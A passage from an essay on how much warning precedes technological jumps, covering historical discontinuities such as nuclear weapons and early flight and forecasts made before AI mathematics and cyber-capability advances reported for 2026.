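| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
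| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, so someone following 100 such trends would expect about one jump every ten years. These jumps account for about 14% of all the progress in the records.

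AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends they thought had jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from a separate list of 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. It estimates that about four of the 50, or 8%, would pass AI Impacts' test, and suggests that even this may be too high.

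The size of a jump also depends on the trend researchers assume. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing at a steady or exponential rate. But warships had been growing faster and faster, on a curve that would reach infinity in the 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Grace expects many small errors in the data, but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events.

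A famous breakthrough does not always cause a jump. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly. The ratings of chess computers did not jump either, and rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

### Explosives before and after 1945

Engineers compare explosives by the weight of TNT needed to do the same work as one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder, which dates from about the year 800, scores about 0.5, and the best chemical explosive of 1942 scored about 2. Explosives had therefore doubled in power twice in 1,142 years, an average of once every 571 years.

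Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki in August 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. That was 2,250 times the previous record, or just over 11 doublings, which would have taken about 6,400 years at the earlier rate. Using less rounded figures, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress. If the earlier growth was linear rather than exponential, the rounded figures give more than three million years. By any of these estimates, the bomb was far outside the trend, but we can't infer from them when nuclear weapons would otherwise have arrived.

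In 1944, a forecaster who knew the whole history of explosives would have predicted a score of about 2 for the next year, with a very narrow range. The forecast would have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000, and the forecaster would have found no sign of this in the historical record.

Someone who followed the cost of explosives might have seen no jump when nuclear weapons arrived. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Making one more nuclear bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including development. These estimates are rough, partly because the TNT price leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb.

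In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin. Splitting a nucleus releases millions of times more energy than a chemical reaction between atoms. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that the United States tried to build a bomb almost as soon as it realised that one was feasible. The first test came in July 1945. Someone who followed nuclear physics could therefore have had more than six years' notice of the bomb, but developments in conventional explosives gave no warning of it.

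### Jumps that somebody planned

Engineers set out to produce eight of the ten large jumps. Isambard Kingdom Brunel meant the *Great Eastern* to be enormous, and the businessman Cyrus Field led five attempts to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic. These jumps surprised people who were watching the wrong measure or didn't know about the project. The builders knew what they were attempting but not whether it would work. One of Field's cables carried messages for about a month in 1858 before it failed, and the next working cable came eight years later.

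Some of these jumps appear in one measure while progress in another is smooth. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 48 km/h, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liners, but it couldn't fly the roughly 2,600 km needed to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes got faster every year without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. When one had the range, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best ship.

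Missiles had to cause a jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic if they made the crossing before aeroplanes had become much faster. An intercontinental missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so, like a thrown stone, it needs a certain starting speed to travel a certain distance. For the Atlantic this is about 7,000 knots (13,000 km/h), while the record in 1945 was 288 knots. Grace points out that anyone who watched the speed of rockets rise could have forecast the jump. As in the dam example, the observer knows the threshold and can measure the approach. However, Grace is writing in hindsight and does not cite anyone who made the forecast.

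The other two jumps, nuclear weapons and the superconductor, depended on new physics. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature. That was only 26 years ahead of the temperature trend, but the surprising material was a sign that a larger jump was possible. The following year, a related ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin.

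A jump can be a sign that faster progress will follow. The pace of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. Grace calls this link a quick observation that needs checking. In one of the trends, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

### What Wilbur Wright said in 1901

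People who argue that no agreed signal will precede advanced AI often cite experts who dismissed a breakthrough shortly before it happened. Wilbur Wright is a common example. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* quotes a 1908 speech in which he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for 50 years". The brothers flew in December 1903.

The wording of Wilbur Wright's 50-year forecast is uncertain. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, he said on the way home from the 1901 glider tests that nobody would fly in the brothers' lifetimes. In another version, he said nobody would fly for a thousand years. The accounts agree that he was discouraged, but he may have chosen the 50-year figure for his speech seven years later.

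His earlier letters were more hopeful, so his forecast became more pessimistic as the event got closer. In September 1900, he told his father that he believed flight was possible and that he could get further than anyone before him, even if complete success did not come at once.

Wilbur had good reason to be pessimistic. The 1901 glider produced much less lift than the brothers had calculated. Their formula used a constant for air pressure whose standard value, 0.005, engineers had accepted for nearly 150 years. The brothers concluded that it should be 0.0033. Lift in the formula is proportional to the constant, so a wing would produce only about two thirds of the lift they had expected. By the end of December they had also tested dozens of wing shapes in a wind tunnel. The problem that Wilbur had expected to take decades took about four months to solve.

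Outsiders made a worse error much closer to the event. In October 1903, ten weeks before the Wrights flew, a New York Times editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. Samuel Langley, a famous scientist with government money, had just failed to launch his machine. The Wrights attracted less attention because they spent little. *They Wouldn't Believe*, a magazine article about the brothers, puts their total expenses at less than $2,000 over more than three years. Two days before the flight, the brothers telegraphed their father that success was assured.

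Even experts who knew that flight was possible disagreed about how soon others would achieve it. According to the quotation site Quotewise, Wilbur Wright said in a speech that he had avoided all predictions since the brothers' own flights proved him wrong. But *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter from January 1908, repeats his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Two years earlier, three aviation pioneers working in France had predicted that France would surpass the Wrights within three months. Twelve days after Wilbur's letter, Henri Farman flew a circle of just over a kilometre near Paris. The Wrights had flown 39 km in 1905, so whether Farman proved Wilbur wrong depends on what counts as a solution.

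### Rutherford, Fermi and the missing idea

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", according to the Times report reproduced by Today in Science History. Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), gives the phrase as "the merest moonshine". A cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) presented his opinion as a finding, reporting that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

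Rutherford's remark was about reactions that physicists caused by firing protons at atoms. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, calls it perfectly reasonable in that context, because the beam uses far more energy than the reactions release. Rutherford also knew how much energy the nucleus held. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

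Rutherford lacked the idea of a chain reaction. If a neutron splits a nucleus and the nucleus releases two more neutrons, these can split two more nuclei, and so on. About 80 doublings are enough to split a kilogram of uranium, without anyone having to fire a particle at each atom. The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled that he thought of the chain reaction soon after he read about Rutherford's talk. Nobody knew which element would work until Hahn and Strassmann split uranium five years later.

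Enrico Fermi's doubts came after that discovery. By Szilard's account, Fermi said in early 1939 that there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction in uranium, and explained that he meant ten per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Rabi was objecting to how likely Fermi thought a danger must be to justify alarm. By March, experiments in New York and Paris had shown that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons. Fermi ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942.

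Szilard's account is also a recollection, but if it is accurate, Fermi's forecast was useful. A 10% chance of a new kind of weapon justified the few weeks of experiments that settled the question. Fermi was far less wrong than the New York Times had been in 1903, and he corrected himself more than six years before the first atomic bomb.

### Breakthroughs that came roughly on time

Experts have forecast other breakthroughs years ahead, with varying success.

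| Breakthrough | Dated statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | May 1961: President Kennedy sets a deadline of the end of the decade | 20 July 1969 |
| Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted in 1964 | July 2011: the director of CERN, the European physics laboratory, expects an answer by the end of 2012 | 4 July 2012 |
| Gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein had predicted | 1981: the physicist Kip Thorne bets on a detection by 2000 | 14 September 2015 |
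| Covid-19 vaccine | March 2020: Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, expects one in 12 to 18 months | US authorisation on 11 December 2020, after nine months |

Kennedy's statement was a goal, but the government funded it heavily, and NASA's budget reached more than 4% of federal spending in 1966. The physics of the journey was well known, but Neil Armstrong later said he had thought the first attempt had only a 50% chance of landing. NASA had planned two more attempts that year. If each had the same chance, independently of the others, the chance of meeting the deadline was 87.5%, so an insider could be fairly confident of a landing by the end of the decade while being very unsure of one in July.

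For the Higgs boson, physicists could calculate how many collisions they needed to either find the particle or rule out the simplest version of it. They could forecast when they would have an answer, but not what it would be. Stephen Hawking lost a $100 bet that they would not find it.

The timing of a gravitational-wave detection depended partly on luck. In 2010, scientists working on the detectors estimated that they would record between 0.4 and 400 neutron-star collisions a year at full sensitivity. The scientists could raise their chances by building better detectors. One that can detect events three times as far away covers 27 times the volume of space, so it should record about 27 times as many. The improved detectors picked up a signal from two black holes, rather than neutron stars, days before their first official run began.

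Vaccine forecasts are easier to score because many people made them in public. In June 2020, researchers at McGill University asked 28 vaccine experts when a Covid-19 vaccine would be available to the general public. Their typical best guess was September or October 2021, and their typical earliest date was June 2021. All American adults were eligible by 19 April 2021, about two months before that earliest date. People who ran the trials were closer. Pfizer's chief executive said in May 2020 that evidence might be ready by the end of October, and the company announced it on 9 November. Sarah Gilbert, who led the Oxford vaccine project, hoped in April that the vaccine would be ready by September, but Britain approved it on 30 December.

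Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial was due to end after 164 infections, so the main uncertainty was how fast the volunteers would catch the virus. The work that made the vaccine possible, including research on related coronaviruses, was already done when the pandemic began.

In all four cases, people knew what they had to build and had the money to build it. But in 1901 the Wrights did not know why their glider lacked lift, and in 1933 Rutherford did not know of any self-sustaining reaction. Waiting for an idea resembles waiting for an event with a constant hazard rate, because nobody can measure how far away the idea is. Once the idea arrives, the forecast can narrow, and the lead time is roughly how long it takes to turn the idea into a working device. Doing so took more than six years for the atomic bomb and about a year for the superconductor that followed the 1986 discovery.

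Forecasts can be wrong even when a project has a budget and an apparent route. The four cases above all succeeded, which makes such projects look more predictable than they are. The National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory, aimed to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers put in. Its target date was 2012, and it succeeded in December 2022. Langley also had a budget and thought he knew the route, since his small models had flown, but he had not worked out how a pilot would control the full-sized machine.

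### Surprises to the public and surprises to insiders

The atomic bomb shocked the public in August 1945, but its makers had expected it for months. In December 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the army's chief of staff that the first bomb should be ready around 1 August 1945. It was ready on time, and the United States dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August.

Experts outside the Manhattan Project were as surprised as everyone else. Ten German nuclear scientists heard the news of Hiroshima in an English country house, where British intelligence was secretly recording them. They included Otto Hahn, whose discovery of nuclear fission had started the work, and Werner Heisenberg, who had led much of Germany's uranium research. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news.

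In 1942 one outsider, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, looked for articles on uranium fission in foreign journals and noticed that the leading researchers had stopped publishing. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

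## Forecasts made before AI capability jumps

The evidence of what the Wright brothers and Rutherford expected comes from letters, speeches and other people's memories. Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check because forecasting sites, expert panels and bettors recorded dates and probabilities before the outcome was known. The clearest cases come from mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether a problem is solved.

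### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians had confirmed it by the next day.

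Only days earlier, the central estimate on Metaculus for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 2035, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). About a month before that, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested 2050. In March, Tao had said that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between two distant areas. It is hard to predict when such an idea will arrive, as it was with the missing idea of a chain reaction in 1933.

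The Metaculus forecast had moved from the 2040s in July (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*) to a median of mid-2035 in November 2026. But that still gave almost no warning. With a constant hazard rate, a mid-2035 median implies a chance of about 8% a year, or 0.9% in any 40 days.

The 2035 figure was probably somewhat later than active forecasters expected, because many people forecast once and never update. If 60 people said 2045 last year and 40 others say 2029 today, the unweighted median is still 2045. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Mowshowitz assumes that an up-to-date figure would have been earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

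Claude made its forecast from scratch, so it couldn't be out of date in this way, but it was worse. When asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, Claude answered 0.05% and said that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated, although the Metaculus median implied nearly twice that. The uncertainty of Claude's forecast, p(1−p), was only 0.0005, and its Brier score was 0.999, almost the worst possible. Claude later said its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as a sign that the proof might already exist. People seldom ask whether a 167-year-old problem will be solved in the next 40 days without a reason, just as they seldom write a tournament question about a war that nobody suspects.

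Superforecasters did better on a broader question. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. After an AI solved one of them in September 2026, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year, according to Williams. That is at least 2.8% a month for the five remaining problems combined. Someone with a low alarm threshold who wanted notice of another result of this size would have received a usable warning.

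A small play-money market on Manifold, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, moved the wrong way. Its prices implied a 25% chance of a published proof by 2028 when it had 16 traders, and 14% when it had 20. With so few traders, a single sceptic could have caused the drop.

### What the public could see beforehand

The proof followed six months of increasingly impressive results.

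| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI announces that an AI has settled a fairly well-known problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture |
| 10 August | Anthropic announces a partial result about the Riemann zeta function |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the flow of fluids |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases more than 700 results, including a weak version of the Riemann hypothesis |
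| 16 November | Alpöge and Claude reach a proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis |
| 20 November | Alpöge announces the proof |

The Riemann hypothesis says that all the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a particular line. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude did not resolve the hypothesis, but raised the share of zeros proven to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

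Howlett, in *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, wrote that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof than it had been a week earlier. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told him there was "no pathway" from these methods to the full hypothesis. Even showing that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would not have been enough, because a vanishingly small share could still lie off it.

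Maynard may well have been right about the methods. The November proof derives from a different argument, by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and Alpöge's timeline starts with an OpenAI result on 6 October. But Maynard also said that the August problem had needed a real new idea and that Claude seemed to have supplied one. The August result was therefore weak evidence about the route to a proof but strong evidence that AI could find new ideas in this part of mathematics, and forecasting the date required considering both.

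The October result was much closer. It showed that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, whereas mathematicians had previously been unable to rule out distances up to 1/2. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that this result already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have. A forecaster who used this bound to measure progress would have seen it stay at 1/2 from 1859, fall to 3/8 on 6 October, and reach zero 41 days later. No trend line through the record before October would have predicted either drop.

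The evening before the announcement, someone at dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that one could no longer be sure of such things, and mentioned the October result. His answer was good, but it was more uncertain than the forecast implied by the question. By then, Alpöge had known for several days what would be announced.

Some mathematicians also knew of a possible proof made without AI, a manuscript of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared with colleagues months earlier. He says it is far from ready, but the public forecasts could not reflect it.

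One response to the surprise is that the problem must have been easier than people thought. This fits the car-in-fog model, since forecasters could watch AI improve but didn't know how good it had to be to solve the problem. Häggström quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who accepts the point and replies that finding much more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier than expected.

### A date forecast that hardly moved

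In October 2024, Metaculus also opened a question on when an AI working independently would solve a Millennium Prize Problem and have the solution published in a peer-reviewed journal (*When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*, Metaculus, 2024).

| Forecast made in | Median | Middle-half range | Chance before 2030 | Wait until the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
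| Early 2025 | December 2033 | before 2030 to June 2046 | 39% | 9 years |
| July 2025 | July 2036 | before 2030 to September 2047 | 28% | 11 years |
| November 2025 | June 2035 | before 2030 to March 2044 | over 25% | 9.5 years |
| June 2026 | December 2035 | before 2030 to August 2045 | 27% | 9.5 years |

Over the about 17 months the table covers, the median forecast date shifted later by two years and the range barely narrowed. The last forecast came after OpenAI's May result and about three months before an AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

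The forecasts look much like those from a constant hazard rate, under which the 75th percentile is always twice as far away as the median. In June 2026, the median was 9.5 years away and the 75th percentile 19.2 years away, and a rate of about 7% a year would produce both. No more than 20 people on the site took part, and they need not have reasoned this way, but together they forecast as if the event were equally likely in any year, given that it hadn't happened yet, and as if they learned little from each passing year.

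On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had released a result about the related Euler equations the night before, according to *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (Buckmaster, 2026). Because two groups reached related results at almost the same time, the advance probably did not depend on one lucky idea, so people who knew about both efforts could have given a much narrower forecast than the public.

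The Navier–Stokes solution doesn't make the Metaculus forecast badly wrong, because a journal still has to publish it and forecasters gave a 27% chance to a date before 2030. Someone who read only the median would have been far more surprised than someone who read the whole distribution.

Forecasts of when anyone, human or AI, would produce the next solution are a better test. In November 2025, the median forecast from 61 Metaculus forecasters was September 2031, and the middle 50% ran from October 2028 to February 2036. OpenAI's solution came ten months later, more than two years before the range began. With a constant hazard rate, a September 2031 median implies about a 9% chance of a solution in those ten months. The range began later than a constant rate would suggest, so the forecasters probably gave a lower chance.

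However, a solution can be dated by its publication or by its official recognition. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, superforecaster Dan Mayland points out that the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. For the only problem it had recognised by then, the wait was seven years. If the forecasters were thinking of official recognition, the earliest possible date is now late 2028, just inside their range, so their forecast could count as accurate even if the solution itself came as a surprise.

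Mayland used these rules in his forecast. Asked for the chance that AI would solve one of the problems by 2027, or substantially help to solve one, he gave 2% because the institute had almost no time left to recognize a solution. The forecast will probably get an excellent Brier score because it correctly predicts what the institute will do, but it was no help in anticipating AI progress. An AI had already solved one of the problems by September 2026.

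Mayland gave 40% for 2030. He relied most on an early 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Press reports later suggested Hassabis meant Navier–Stokes. A rival company solved it about 20 months after the remark. Forecasters had to decide whether to believe a well-informed source with an interest in the answer, as they did with the American warnings before the invasion of Ukraine. Hassabis was nearly right, but many confident predictions by AI executives fail and so attract less attention.

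Other forecasts of the same kind of event disagreed widely. In July 2025, the Manifold market *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 55% to the years 2025 to 2029, while Metaculus gave 28% to any date before 2030, although its rules were stricter. An older Metaculus question, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, had 182 forecasters, many more than the later ones. It stood at 58% in January 2025, by which time it had closed to new forecasts. That seems inconsistent with the November 2025 forecast, which gave only a 25% chance of a solution by October 2028. The older crowd was closer to the truth, but one question isn't enough to tell whether it was better informed or just more optimistic.

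Some of the confident forecasts were right. In January 2025, Metaculus put the chance that an AI would solve one of the problems before July at 0.8%, and none did.

### Expert panels from 2022 to 2025

Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The tournament included several questions about AI, and the table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

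| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold medal standard in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the four outcomes a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%. Both groups were much too optimistic about green energy, so they were not simply sceptical about technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

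Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, beat the typical individual in the tournament. The median forecast of all participants did better than individuals but did not beat extending the current trend. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

The Olympiad forecast did get closer as the event approached. In July 2025, shortly before the result, Metaculus forecasters expected a publicly available language model to win gold by about 10 January 2026. Since the Olympiad takes place every summer, a January median may mean that about half expected success in July 2025 and half expected it later. The contest has a fixed date and a numerical score, so people could see how far AI was from a medal, but nobody had a comparable score for progress towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

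The institute's later surveys use a larger panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. LEAP's second survey, *Wave 2* (2025), ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025 and included 277 of the experts and 58 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20.4% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. The experts gave a 60% chance for 2040.

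OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes solution almost exactly a year after that survey closed. Spread evenly over the years to the end of 2030, a 20% forecast would imply only about a 4% chance in the first year, though here too the institute's two-year wait may have lowered the answers. In 2022 the experts had given the Olympiad medal nearly four times the probability that superforecasters did. By 2025 the two groups agreed almost perfectly, and both expected slower progress than occurred. As with economists before a recession, their agreement was weak evidence that their forecasts were accurate.

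### A bet conceded three years early

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI models would not be able to write, on their own, number theory papers that matched the standard of *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals. Litt put up $750 against Besiroglu's $250, so the bet made financial sense for him only if he thought his chance of losing was below 25%.

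According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt conceded the bet in early August 2026, days after OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had solved ten open problems. No AI had yet met the bet's terms, but in under 18 months Litt had gone from thinking this unlikely by 2030 to thinking it almost certain to happen very soon.

Litt's concession was a much better warning than the Metaculus forecast. He conceded about five weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement and three and a half months before the Riemann proof. He may have revisited his forecast because he had money and a public reputation at stake, whereas the people who had answered a question about 2035 had little reason to return to it.

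His explanation of the mistake is relevant to how people look for warning signs. He had expected AI to do mathematics in a more human way, so that a model able to write one paper of *Annals* quality could write any of them. That has not happened, and he says the best AI work still covers only a small part of what mathematicians do. He had discussed this unevenness in January 2026 in *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

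But he had also thought the models lacked abilities they would need. Some were easier to acquire than he expected, and others turned out unnecessary because the models were so strong in other ways. Someone who lists the skills a human needs for a task and waits for AI to gain each one may therefore get no warning, since a model can do the task while still lacking several of them.

### Progress that followed the trend

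Test scores have often been easier to predict than mathematical discoveries. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in 2025 that the length of software task a model can complete half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years. A forecaster can extend this trend to estimate when a model will handle a week's work. Forecasters have also predicted scores on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems. In July 2025, traders in the Manifold market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* thought 2026 was the most likely year, at 41%, with 2027 at 26%. In September 2026, an OpenAI model scored 97.6% on the revised version of the hardest part of the test, according to the technology site QbitAI.

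Metaculus has done better than guessing on AI questions in general. In an early analysis, its crowd had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. On 88 questions about dates and quantities, its average error on a similar scale was 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that treats all answers in the allowed range as equally likely. These averages include many ordinary questions and don't measure how well the crowd forecasts before a jump.

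It is harder to predict what a model will be able to do outside the test. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced a second test of only problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI thought AI would probably soon solve a problem that no human had. The forecast was correct but gave no date or scale. According to Metaculus, the official count of solved problems on the test was still one or none on 1 May. OpenAI settled the Erdős conjecture 19 days later and released its 700 results in October.

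A count of solved problems stays near zero while every problem is too hard, and then may rise all at once. Scores on easier problems rise earlier but soon reach the maximum, after which they no longer show differences between models. To follow progress continuously, forecasters need problems at every level of difficulty in between.

### A jump of seven months

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. To find out whether the model was a jump, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of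 1 to 5.

Anyone planning by the trend would have expected a model this strong around November 2026, and would have had seven months less to prepare than they thought. Seven months is tiny next to the jumps of a century or more that AI Impacts found in older technologies, but AI is also advancing much faster. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a British government estimate that AI's hacking abilities double every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At the newer rate, a model seven months ahead of the trend would be more than three times as capable as expected, if the two measures were on the same scale.

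The faster doubling also makes the size of the jump uncertain. If the trend has steepened, a straight line fitted from early 2025 will underestimate every new model, and GPT-5.5 was also above the line. But Mythos 5 followed in June and improved only modestly on Mythos Preview, which looks more like a single leap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, which fits either reading.

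The jump was also clearest in exploiting known software flaws, which is what most of the tests measured. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations were searching much harder. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

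Experts took about two months to agree on even this much. Some of the first testers had an early version of the model about as good as GPT-5.5, and several older tests were too easy to separate the two. A jump can therefore be hard to see even after it has happened if models already reach the maximum score on the tests people are watching.

### Forecasts of general AI

General AI usually means a system that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. Forecasts of when it will arrive have clearly moved earlier, but there is little sign that their range has narrowed more than the shorter wait alone would explain.

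Moving a forecast earlier also shrinks its range. With a constant hazard rate, the range covering the middle 50% of outcomes is always about 1.6 times as long as the median wait. A forecaster who moves the median from 30 years away to 10 therefore cuts that range from about 48 years to 16, but has learned only that the hazard rate is higher. A forecast becomes sharper in a useful sense only if its range shrinks by a larger proportion than its median wait.

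In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. But the 10% and 50% dates were still 20 years apart, and both were close to where a constant hazard rate of 3% a year would put them. Like the Metaculus forecasters who followed the Millennium problems, the researchers as a group gave no particular year a higher risk than the years around it.

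Some people who follow AI closely now give much narrower and earlier dates. Aaronson wrote in November 2026 that many of the smartest people he knew expected AI to begin improving itself within 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks the best systems may be capable of improving themselves within months. If some people expect an event next year and others expect it in decades, the combined forecast can be wide even if each person's forecast is narrow. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that general AI would exist by 2030, and subject experts gave 9%.

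Forecasts can also move too far after a surprise. In the week of the Riemann proof, the price of a contract on whether anyone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from about 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the new one an overreaction. He also thinks the 16% chance traders gave to a verified answer within 37 days was too high. If the problem is still open at the end of 2027, the rise will look like a false alarm, though the traders behind it will have had more than a year to change their minds.

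## How much warning to expect before a rapid AI capability jump

In 2017, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event will ever make it generally accepted that advanced AI is near. He compared this to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

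Yudkowsky's explanation is that people fear looking foolish. Visible smoke is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, but when an alarm rings, everyone knows at once that leaving is acceptable. He expected no such signal for general AI until somebody had built it, because people can argue about what every earlier sign means. For example, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned that AI was improving, but also that chess was easier to automate than they had thought.

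Yudkowsky also thought that most people are badly placed to judge how close a breakthrough is, because its date depends on what the best-informed people know. Researchers always find their current work hard, so its difficulty doesn't show that the goal is far away. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that general AI was distant, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that people who wait until the danger is clear to prepare will start too late, if they start at all.

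Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in 2021 that Yudkowsky had misjudged what holds people back. The students may have stayed not only because they feared embarrassment but also because the others' calm suggested that the smoke was harmless. People also respond to many dangers without an alarm, as evidence builds up and people they trust begin to act. Yudkowsky and Grace can therefore agree that no single sign will settle the matter but disagree about whether anyone needs one.

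### The two arguments in 2026

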